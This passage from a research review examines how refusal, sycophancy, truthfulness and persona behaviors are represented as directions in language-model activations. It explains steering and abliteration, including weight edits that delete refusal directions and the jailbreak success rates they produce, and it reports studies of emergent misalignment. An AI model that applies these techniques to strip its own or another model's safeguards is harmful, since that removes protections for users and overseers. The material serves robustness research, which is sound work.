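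The researchers tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions from it and deleting each one separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit. One possible reason is that small models' activations have fewer entries, with 1,536 in Qwen2.5 1.5B compared with 5,120 in the 14B version.

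A simple estimate suggests that a two-dimensional refusal cone is weak evidence for a second refusal direction, because a single direction could produce the same result. Suppose that only one direction $v$ matters and that it runs through the middle of the cone. Deleting a vector at an angle $\theta$ to $v$ leaves a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the signal along $v$. For the edge vectors of an $N$-dimensional cone, that fraction is $1 - 1/N$, which is half in two dimensions and 80% in five. If refusal fails once the signal drops by half, one direction could explain the two-dimensional cone but hardly the five-dimensional one. This estimate ignores what later layers do.

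Deleting one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in a later layer. Suppose an activation has components of 3 along $v$ and 2 along $r$, where $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular. Deleting $v$ leaves the component along $r$ at 2. If the next layer adds half of the component along $v$ to the component along $r$, the component along $r$ becomes 3.5 in the normal run but stays at 2 in the run without $v$.

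To find representationally independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added another term to the loss that penalizes any change, at any layer, in how strongly one direction appears in the activations when the other is removed. Each new direction they found was less effective than the last. Prompts can also affect at least one of these directions. The researchers optimized nonsense suffixes to suppress it, and these defeated refusal 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. This result makes the direction less likely to be an artifact of editing activations. The researchers acknowledge that using the same target replies in every search may keep them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

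### Refusing for different reasons

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) call a behavior $t$-dimensional if control over it improves as they use more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. This must hold both when they add the directions to produce the behavior and when they delete them to suppress it. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted only coherent replies as successes.

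By this measure, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models. This is compatible with the cones, since several directions can each work alone even if adding a second to the first has no further effect. In Llama, directions from an uncentered singular value decomposition worked, but those from principal component analysis did not. Principal component analysis centers the data, which may have removed the refusal direction, as in the example with the four harmful prompts.

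The result was different when a system prompt told the models to refuse everything. Deleting even five directions did not suppress these instructed refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it made the text incoherent. Deleting the directions for harmful requests also had little effect on instructed refusals. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues computed the directions for harmful requests from harmful and harmless prompts, but computed those for instructed refusal from refusing and complying replies. The five directions may have failed because of where they were computed, and a single direction computed elsewhere might still suppress instructed refusals.

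Steering a model toward an unrelated behavior can weaken refusal as a side effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the component along a single refusal direction from the steering vector reduces this effect. Removing a four- or eight-dimensional refusal subspace instead brought no meaningful extra safety and interfered more with the intended behavior.

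Refusing a request is also different from recognizing that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed markers after the request. When a model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were close to those for requests the model answered. Activations at the first position therefore give a harmfulness direction, and those at the second give a refusal direction.

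Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish them. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

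A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in context. If so, the test is less clear, because the model might answer "No" either because its judgment has not changed or because the direction favors negative words. This ambiguity does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction.

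The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for both the number of directions and robustness. The LessWrong version reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so the dimension may be higher at the end of the request than at the end of the prompt. The harmfulness signal can persist when refusal does not, since fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful requests hardly changed it. A detector using this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But a model that recognizes harm and answers anyway is not safe by itself. *HARC* (2026), which also treats the two directions as separable, proposes fine-tuning that couples them.

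### Over-refusal

Refusals also differ by subject, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories. The clearest comparison of dimension is between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). Maskey and colleagues found that over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B needed more components than refusal of harmful requests, based on 48 over-refusals and 75 refusals of harmful requests. The smaller sample of over-refusals cannot explain the difference, since fewer examples normally need fewer components.

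They show those counts only as a graph, but give figures for a related measure in three models. For each type of refusal, they computed one direction per task, such as translation or keyword extraction, and asked how much of the whole set a single best direction could capture. If these shares refer to squared singular values, their reciprocals are stable ranks:

| Model | Over-refusal: share captured | Stable rank | Harmful requests: share captured | Stable rank |
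|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 2.1 | 79.7% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 1.3 | 78.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 1.5 | 73.5% | 1.4 |

Over-refusal has the higher dimension in all three models, but the difference is large only in Llama, so Maskey and colleagues treat their over-refusal result as established in Llama and weaker in the other two.

The researchers also attacked both behaviors in Llama. Deleting a direction computed from refusals of harmful requests cut those refusals from 65% to 20%, and over-refusal from 55% to 25%. Over-refusal, which has the higher dimension, fell less, as the hypothesis predicts. But a direction computed from refusals of harmful requests would probably reduce those refusals more whatever the dimensions were. When the researchers used directions specific to each task instead, over-refusal fell to zero.

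### Truthfulness

Studies of truthfulness usually compare activations on true and false statements. They measure whether a model represents truth, not whether it tells the truth. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that this representation occupies two dimensions, because classifiers trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

A toy example shows how that can happen. Suppose true affirmative statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), while true negated statements have (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). The first entry is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. But the difference in means for affirmative statements points along (1, 1), and every negated statement has a projection of zero onto that direction. A researcher who used only affirmative statements would find one direction and miss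 the second.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models. If the two directions were exact opposites, they would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1. The maximum for two directions is 2. Their effective rank was 1.73 with one kind of classifier and 1.93 with a better one. This measure can take fractional values, unlike the count that Pan and colleagues call effective rank.

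The dimension may not be a fixed property of a model. In the small models that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* covers, the more facts the model could not produce, the greater the advantage of a classifier that used the whole activation over a single direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also change with the layer, task type and prompt instructions.

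### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The two kinds of agreement have similar directions in early layers but diverge from about layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.07. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stays below 0.2 in every layer.

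*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compares subspaces instead of single directions. The ten-dimensional subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement overlapped less than those from random divisions of the same data (a similarity of 0.153, against an average of 0.317). Yet the steering direction, computed at layer 8, lay about equally within both subspaces. A behavior can therefore have a distinct subspace even if the usual steering direction doesn't isolate it.

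Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B by apparent motive: warmth, approval-seeking and avoiding conflict. They put the model in 948 situations with social pressure, each with a persona prompt for one of the motives and again with a neutral prompt, then subtracted the neutral activation to isolate the persona's effect. Replies from the three personas were hard to tell apart, but the activations were perfectly separable from layer 14 on.

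Jain and colleagues then took the eight leading principal components for each persona. Adding them to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. Deleting them from runs with the persona changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as erasing the whole layer did, after a correction for random deletions. They conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. If so, sycophancy would be a rare example of the backup structure a defender might want.

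However, they deleted the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, whereas Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction at every layer and token. After a single deletion, later layers can still get information about the persona from earlier tokens, even if the behavior uses only one direction. The effect may therefore have been weak because the deletion covered so little of the run, not because the behavior uses many directions.

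### The assistant's character

Chat models normally behave as a helpful assistant but can play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions while playing each of 275 characters, from "consultant" to "ghost". They averaged the activations for each character and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance.

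The 19 components describe the whole range of characters, but the assistant's own position is simpler. On the first component it lies 3% of the way in from the end of the range, whereas on the next nine it is at least 27% in. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a single "Assistant Axis", which runs from the average of the other characters to the assistant. Steering the models along this axis, away from the assistant, made them more willing to adopt other identities. A trait can thus depend heavily on one direction even in a space that needs 19 components to describe, so the number of components needed to explain the variance is a poor guide to how many directions an attacker would have to change.

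### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It is damage to trained behavior and not itself an aligned behavior, but its dimension shows how small a sufficient change can be. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a setup from 2025 in which a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1, the addition is the product of two vectors:

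$$W' = W + p\,q^{\mathsf T}$$

The new term adds a multiple of $p$ to the output, in proportion to the input's component along $q$. Fine-tuning can therefore change that layer's output along only one direction. Later layers can turn this change into many different ones, so the resulting behavior may involve more directions than the rank of the update.

Counts of the directions involved in the effect of fine-tuning are higher. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that the ten leading components hold 60 to 70% of the information about misalignment. The printed formula decomposes the fine-tuned model's activations rather than their difference from the original model's, so some of these components may reflect the content of the prompts.

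*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that deleting a small subspace from the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Adding the small subspace to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But three edits to the weights after training failed to remove the tendency, and in one case about 97% of the signal formed again inside the cleared subspace. In this model, at least, low dimension made the behavior easy to prevent during fine-tuning but didn't make it easy to remove afterwards.

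### Which counts are comparable

The main counts measure different things, even when the word "dimension" or "rank" appears in each:

| Behavior | Source | What the count measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of jailbreaks | Pan and colleagues | Directions for a fixed share of the change from training | 1 in early layers, more in later ones |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Wollschläger and colleagues | Size of a cone whose directions each control refusal | Up to 5 |
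| Refusal of harmful requests | Wang and colleagues | Directions after which control stops improving | 1 |
| Instructed refusal | Wang and colleagues | Directions after which control stops improving | No reliable control with 5 |
| Representing truth | *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* | Effective rank of two classifier directions | 1.73 or 1.93 |
| Playing characters | Lu and colleagues | Components for 70% of the variance | 4 to 19 |
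| Emergent misalignment | *An Emergent Mirage* | Rank of a weight change that can cause it | 1 |

These figures can be compared fairly only within a study. That leaves four comparisons: over-refusal with refusal of harmful requests, the three kinds of sycophancy with each other, supervised fine-tuning with preference optimization and, with the reservation about where the directions came from, the two kinds of refusal in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The figures therefore don't show that a model's character is harder to change than its refusals.

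Even a shared measure may not be enough to test the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues define dimension by the success of adding and deleting directions, so their count cannot independently predict whether those attacks succeed. A proper test would measure the dimension of several behaviors without attacking them, rank the behaviors by dimension, and then apply the same attacks to each. No published study appears to have done this.

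*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to comparing behaviors by dimension, but it ranks its 36 behaviors by separability instead. Steering worked better when examples with and without the behavior overlapped less along the difference-in-means direction. High dimension could contribute to the overlap, because examples that shift the activation in many different ways will have small or uneven components along any one direction. But a one-dimensional behavior with a weak signal would also show overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation across several model families, and cautions that a third variable could explain both the separation and the success of steering.

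## Steering: pushing along one direction

Pushing a model's activations along one direction can control a behavior that the model represents in many dimensions. The push only has to move the activations across the boundary where later layers switch between refusing and answering, and it doesn't have to erase the representation. Extra dimensions can still affect how hard an attacker has to push and how easily the attacker finds a direction that works.

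### Crossing the boundary

Suppose the later layers refuse whenever $w^{\mathsf T}x > b$, where $w$ is a unit vector and $b$ is a threshold. Adding $\alpha r$ to the activation changes $w^{\mathsf T}x$ by $\alpha\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and $w$. For any angle below 90°, refusal stops once

$$-\alpha \;\geq\; \frac{w^{\mathsf T}x - b}{\cos\theta}$$

A prompt that lies 3 above the threshold needs a push of 3 if $r$ equals $w$, and a push of 6 if the two directions are 60° apart. Harmful prompts may differ from one another in hundreds of other directions, but those differences don't change the size of the push needed.

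A single flat boundary is the easiest case for the attacker. For a harder case, take the earlier example with five refusal strengths, a threshold of 5 and a layer that ignores negative values. Deleting the shared direction from the prompt (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) left a total of 8, so the model still refused. Subtracting 6 from every entry instead gives (4, −6, −6, −6, −6). With the negative values ignored, the total is 4, so the model no longer refuses. The same vector works on prompts with the 10 in any other entry, and the difference in means again gives its direction.

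This requires a longer push. The vector has length $6\sqrt{5} \approx 13.4$, although a push of 6 would be enough for an attacker who knew which entry to target. With $k$ such directions, the length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Longer pushes disturb more of the model's other behavior. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3 8B, subtracting the refusal vector more than doubled the model's loss on its own harmless replies. Spreading refusal over more directions therefore makes steering more disruptive to the model's other behavior, but does not rule it out.

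*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar shift in real models. Steering the models for harmless purposes moved the activations of harmful prompts toward those typical of harmless prompts. It also made refusal words less likely in the first few tokens of the reply, which largely determine whether the model refuses.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that steering leaves out much of refusal's structure. Its eleven sets of prompts cover harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with crimes; requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities; and requests that treat the model as a person. One set consists of harmless requests that look harmful. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal (or, for the last set, that test over-refusal)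 and 32 harmless prompts.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95.

The similarities are harder to interpret because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts, which could by itself produce values near 0.5. If the averages for the ten categories and for the harmless pool all lay at the same distance from a common center, in perpendicular directions, any two of these ten directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The part the directions share may therefore represent little more than distance from ordinary harmless prompts.

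That shared part could still be enough for steering. Eleven unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have a stable rank of only 1.8, although the 80% rule counts seven components. Each vector has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. If refusal depends on the component along the average, an attacker can steer along any of the eleven by pushing only 1.35 times as far as along the average. The choice of direction matters more for deletion, because deleting one category's direction removes only half of the shared component from another category's prompts, while deleting the average direction removes all of it.

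The experiments broadly fit this picture. The researchers steered three models toward refusal and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. In a separate test they deleted each direction and counted how many of the model's original refusals disappeared. The results for Qwen 7B include a mixed direction, which they computed from prompts in all eleven sets:

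| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after steering | Harmless prompts refused after steering | Original refusals lost after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 94% | 97% | 12.5% |
| Help with crimes | 97% | 100% | 48.3% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Treating the model as a person | 96% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Incomplete requests | 50% | 47% | 1.3% |
| Over-refusal | 96% | 100% | 73.5% |
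| Mixed | n/a | n/a | 87.1% |

Steering along these directions made Qwen refuse nearly everything, except for the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly changed its refusal rates and was also the weakest in Llama-3 8B. Deleting directions gave much more varied results. In Gemma, no single-category direction removed more than 14.1% of refusals, but the mixed direction removed 81.1%. In Llama, the figures were 39.1% and 69.5%.

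The steering results look especially uniform because the pushes were so strong. Once a model refuses almost every prompt, the directions can't differ much in their effects. Weaker pushes produced a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together, though the directions for requests with no safety problem took effect more gradually.

The paper says that deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% for categories unrelated to safety. This is hard to reconcile with the results on the mixed test prompts, where deleting the same direction removed only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. The tests may have used different prompts or settings, so the exact size of the deletion effects is uncertain.

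The extra directions mostly change the wording of the refusal. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for treating the model as a person, all 25 sampled refusals cited the limits of an AI system, while all 25 along the general safety direction cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where even the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

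The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into a small number of recurring features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. Steering along the average direction of ten refusal features increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

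### When steering for something else weakens refusal

These experiments pushed toward refusal, but an attacker pushes away from it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied pushes in both directions, using vectors that were not meant to affect refusal. They built the vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' replies to JailbreakBench's harmful requests.

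Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points when requests contained no jailbreak. Combined with a simple jailbreak template, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. The trait's name was a poor predictor of the effect. For instance, steering toward self-awareness made models less safe, while steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

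A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. Li and colleagues compared the cosine between each vector and the refusal direction with how fast the attack success rate rose with steering strength. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. In the 32B model, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised the rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular one. These figures are for the jailbreak that gave the clearest results, which dictates the opening of the reply.

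To test whether the overlap caused the whole effect, Li and colleagues deleted each steering vector's component along the refusal direction $r$ before adding the vector to the activations. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success rate by only 15 to 25%. They suggest that vectors that oppose $r$ also tend to oppose other directions that matter for safety, which would explain why the overlap correlates strongly with the total damage but accounts for only part of it. They also suggest that later layers may turn the remaining part of the vector into a push against refusal.

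In a follow-up, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched by gradient descent for a better direction to remove. They rewarded refusal of harmful requests, subject to limits on over-refusal and on changes to the intended steering effect. Their average attack success rates cover three steered traits and seven attack settings:

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
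|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase in the three models, while removing the learned direction undid most or all of it. In the two Qwen models, removing the learned direction brought the rate below the unsteered level, so the edited vector must have been pushing toward refusal, which the search rewarded.

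One well-chosen direction is always enough to repair one steering vector, so a successful repair doesn't show that a single direction carries safety. Let $p$ be the part of a steering vector $v$ that lies in the subspace where it damages refusal. Whether that subspace has one dimension or fifty, $p$ is one vector, and removing its direction from $v$ leaves $v - p$, which has no component in the subspace. This would explain why Li and Kasneci gained no meaningful extra safety by removing four or eight dimensions. To learn about the dimension of the subspace, one would have to check whether different steering vectors need different directions removed.

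### Why some behaviors are hard to steer

Steering often works badly for behaviors other than refusal. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which covered one trait each. They measured how strongly the model favored the answer that shows the trait by subtracting the other answer's score from that answer's score. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined *steerability* as the slope of the best-fit line for the average difference against steering strength.

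In several datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the trait was labeled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these in the data. Datasets that were steerable in one model tended to be steerable in the other, which suggests that steerability depends mostly on the behavior or on the questions used to test it. Tan and colleagues proposed that some unsteerable behaviors might be several behaviors inside the model. If so, high dimension would make a behavior harder to steer.

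In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-2 7B, using 36 datasets of the same kind. For each question, they took the activation with the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the activation with the answer that doesn't. The steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. They measured *agreement* as the average cosine between the individual differences and $s$.

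Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way where agreement was higher. Overall, it moved about a third of questions the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains the role of agreement by cancellation. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$, then

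$$M = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert\Delta_i\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert} \geq 1$$

with $M = 1$ only when all the differences point the same way. In the most steerable datasets $M$ was about 2, and in the least steerable it was above 4. If the differences all have the same length, the average cosine is $1/M$, or about 0.5 in the best datasets and less than 0.25 in the worst.

Agreement among the differences $\Delta_i$ also limits how widely they spread across directions. If they have equal length, the matrix with the $\Delta_i$ as its rows has a stable rank of at most $M^2$, which is 4 when $M$ is 2 and 16 when $M$ is 4.

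*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports correlations for six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety. Agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82 across the models. A signal-to-noise ratio correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. This ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations.

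Part of this correlation may arise because the steering vector is shorter when differences cancel, so the same strength setting produces a weaker push. An attacker could make up for that by raising the strength. To check this on the personality datasets, the researchers used the vector's squared length alone as a predictor. The signal-to-noise ratio still predicted steerability better in five of the six models. A shorter vector also wouldn't easily explain why low agreement makes steering go the wrong way more often.

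Some evidence also suggests that raising agreement does not improve steering. Braun's thesis compares seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more closely, but no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. Agreement may therefore reflect how the model represents a behavior rather than cause steering to work. However, all the tests used the format of the simplest prompt type, which may have favored that type.

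An attacker who can search for good settings can also do better than these studies suggest. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful single direction often exists even for difficult behaviors, but takes longer to find. They searched over layers and strengths, with 50 trials per search, instead of fixing the layer in advance. When the direction for a behavior varied more from one question to another, the best score tended to be lower ($r = -0.46$) and getting within 5% of it tended to take more trials ($r = 0.44$). Searching only the layers where the direction was most consistent across questions cut the number of trials by 39.8% on average.

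### Agreement is not dimension

*Signatures of Steerability* also compares steerability with an estimate of dimension itself. The three measures correlate with it as follows, with each range covering the six models:

| Measure | All datasets | Personality | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
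| Estimated dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.29 to −0.07 | 0.19 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.62 |

The last row is negative only for personality traits. It would be negative throughout if low dimension made behaviors easy to steer. Across all models and datasets, the correlation also falls to 0.07 after a correction for differences between layers.

However, this is a weak test of the hypothesis. The estimate compares each difference's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest. Adding the same vector to every difference changes none of these distances, so the estimate ignores the shared shift that steering uses. The estimate is also unrelated to the quantity that Ipsen and Saibaba call intrinsic dimension. Stable rank without centering would be a better test, but the study does not include it. The safety questions also test whether a model picks the safe answer from a list,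 not whether it refuses a request.

Even a better measure of dimension could wrongly predict how easy a behavior is to steer, because steering depends on what the examples have in common. Suppose $u$ is a unit vector and every difference is $3u$ plus a part of length 4 in one of hundreds of perpendicular directions. The behavior looks high-dimensional, but the differences average out to roughly $3u$, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with that average. By the standard of Braun's datasets, the behavior should be easy to steer. Training that spreads refusal over many directions this way would leave the attacker's best direction in place.

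The opposite case is a one-dimensional behavior that is hard to steer. If half of the harmful prompts shift the activation by $+5u$ and the other half by $-5u$, the average shift is zero, so the difference in means does not reveal $u$. If the model refuses whenever the shift is large in either direction, a fixed push along $u$ moves one half of the prompts toward the refusal boundary and the other half further into refusal. Deleting the component along $u$ would stop refusal in both halves.

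## Abliteration: deleting one direction or several

Abliteration edits a model's weights once so that the model never produces the part of the activation that directional ablation would remove. The edit can remove one direction or several, so researchers can vary the number and measure how much refusal remains. If extra directions make refusal more robust, deleting only one direction should leave much of the refusal in place.

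### From activations to weights

The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up before the first layer. Each attention or MLP part computes what it adds to the stream by multiplying an internal vector $z$ by a matrix $W$. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the edit replaces $W$ with

$$W' = (I - RR^{\mathsf T})\,W$$

The part then adds

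$$W'z = Wz - RR^{\mathsf T}(Wz)$$

to the stream, which is its old output without the components along the columns of $R$. Once every matrix that writes to the stream has this edit, nothing can put a component along those directions into any activation. The model behaves exactly as it would under directional ablation at every layer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) edits the embedding matrix and the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts. Deleting one direction this way, taken from the same layer and token position in every model, doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in 10 of 12 models.

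With one direction, $R$ is the single column $r$ and $RR^{\mathsf T}$ is $rr^{\mathsf T}$. In the toy example with $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), a part that used to add (5, 5) now adds (0.8, −0.6). With $k$ directions, the change $-RR^{\mathsf T}W$ has a rank of at most $k$, so researchers describe such edits as "low-rank". A strength $\lambda$ can also scale the edit:

$$W' = W - \lambda\,rr^{\mathsf T}W$$

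This leaves a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the component along $r$. A strength $\lambda$ above 1 reverses the component's sign, which pushes harmful prompts away from refusal in proportion to how strongly they triggered it.

The columns of $R$ have to be perpendicular, because deleting overlapping directions one after another can leave a component along a direction already deleted. Suppose two refusal directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 60° apart, and an activation of length 1 lies in their plane at right angles to $r_2$. Deleting $r_2$ changes nothing, but deleting $r_1$ afterwards leaves a vector of length 0.5 with a component of 0.43 along $r_2$. Repeating the procedure at every layer shrinks this remainder.

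### One direction against several in the same model

Winninger's results for Qwen3 8B are part of a comparison of five models. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The last three columns use the directions from Winninger's classifier.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | 1 deleted | 3 deleted | 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
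| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Deleting one direction is enough to pass 50% in the two smallest Qwen3 models, while the 8B model passes it only with three. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviors in higher-dimensional subspaces. But Qwen2.5 7B is almost as large as Qwen3 8B, and deleting one direction from it gave 77%. The two generations were trained differently, and the Qwen3 models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so size may not explain the difference. In the 14B model, deleting five directions instead of three added only two points, which could mean that refusal uses many more directions or that the method never found the right ones.

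Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, tested up to seven directions in eight models. They used a self-organizing map, an algorithm that spreads a set of points over the regions where data are dense. Their map placed 16 points among the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts, and subtracting the harmless average from each point gave 16 candidate directions. They proved that a map with a single point settles close to the harmful average, so the difference in means is a special case of their method. An automated search then chose the combination of two to seven candidates that worked best on separate prompts. They deleted these from the activations at every layer and measured attack success on 159 HarmBench requests. For comparison, they also tested the best single direction from Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search:

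| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Gradient search | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
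| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with a defense | 0% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Deleting several directions worked best in every model, but the comparison was biased in favor of this method. The search could choose among 16 candidates for each combination, while the difference in means is a single fixed vector. A fairer baseline would be the best single candidate out of the 16. The search also ran four times as many trials for combinations of four or more directions as for smaller ones.

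For Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means reached 38.9%, but one direction from the gradient search reached 91.8%, so a better single direction accounts for most of the gain that several directions appeared to bring. The single-direction result for Llama-3 8B also looks low. When Arditi and colleagues deleted one direction from that model, a judge rated 85% of its replies to JailbreakBench unsafe, though the different benchmark and judge may explain some of the gap. Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B.

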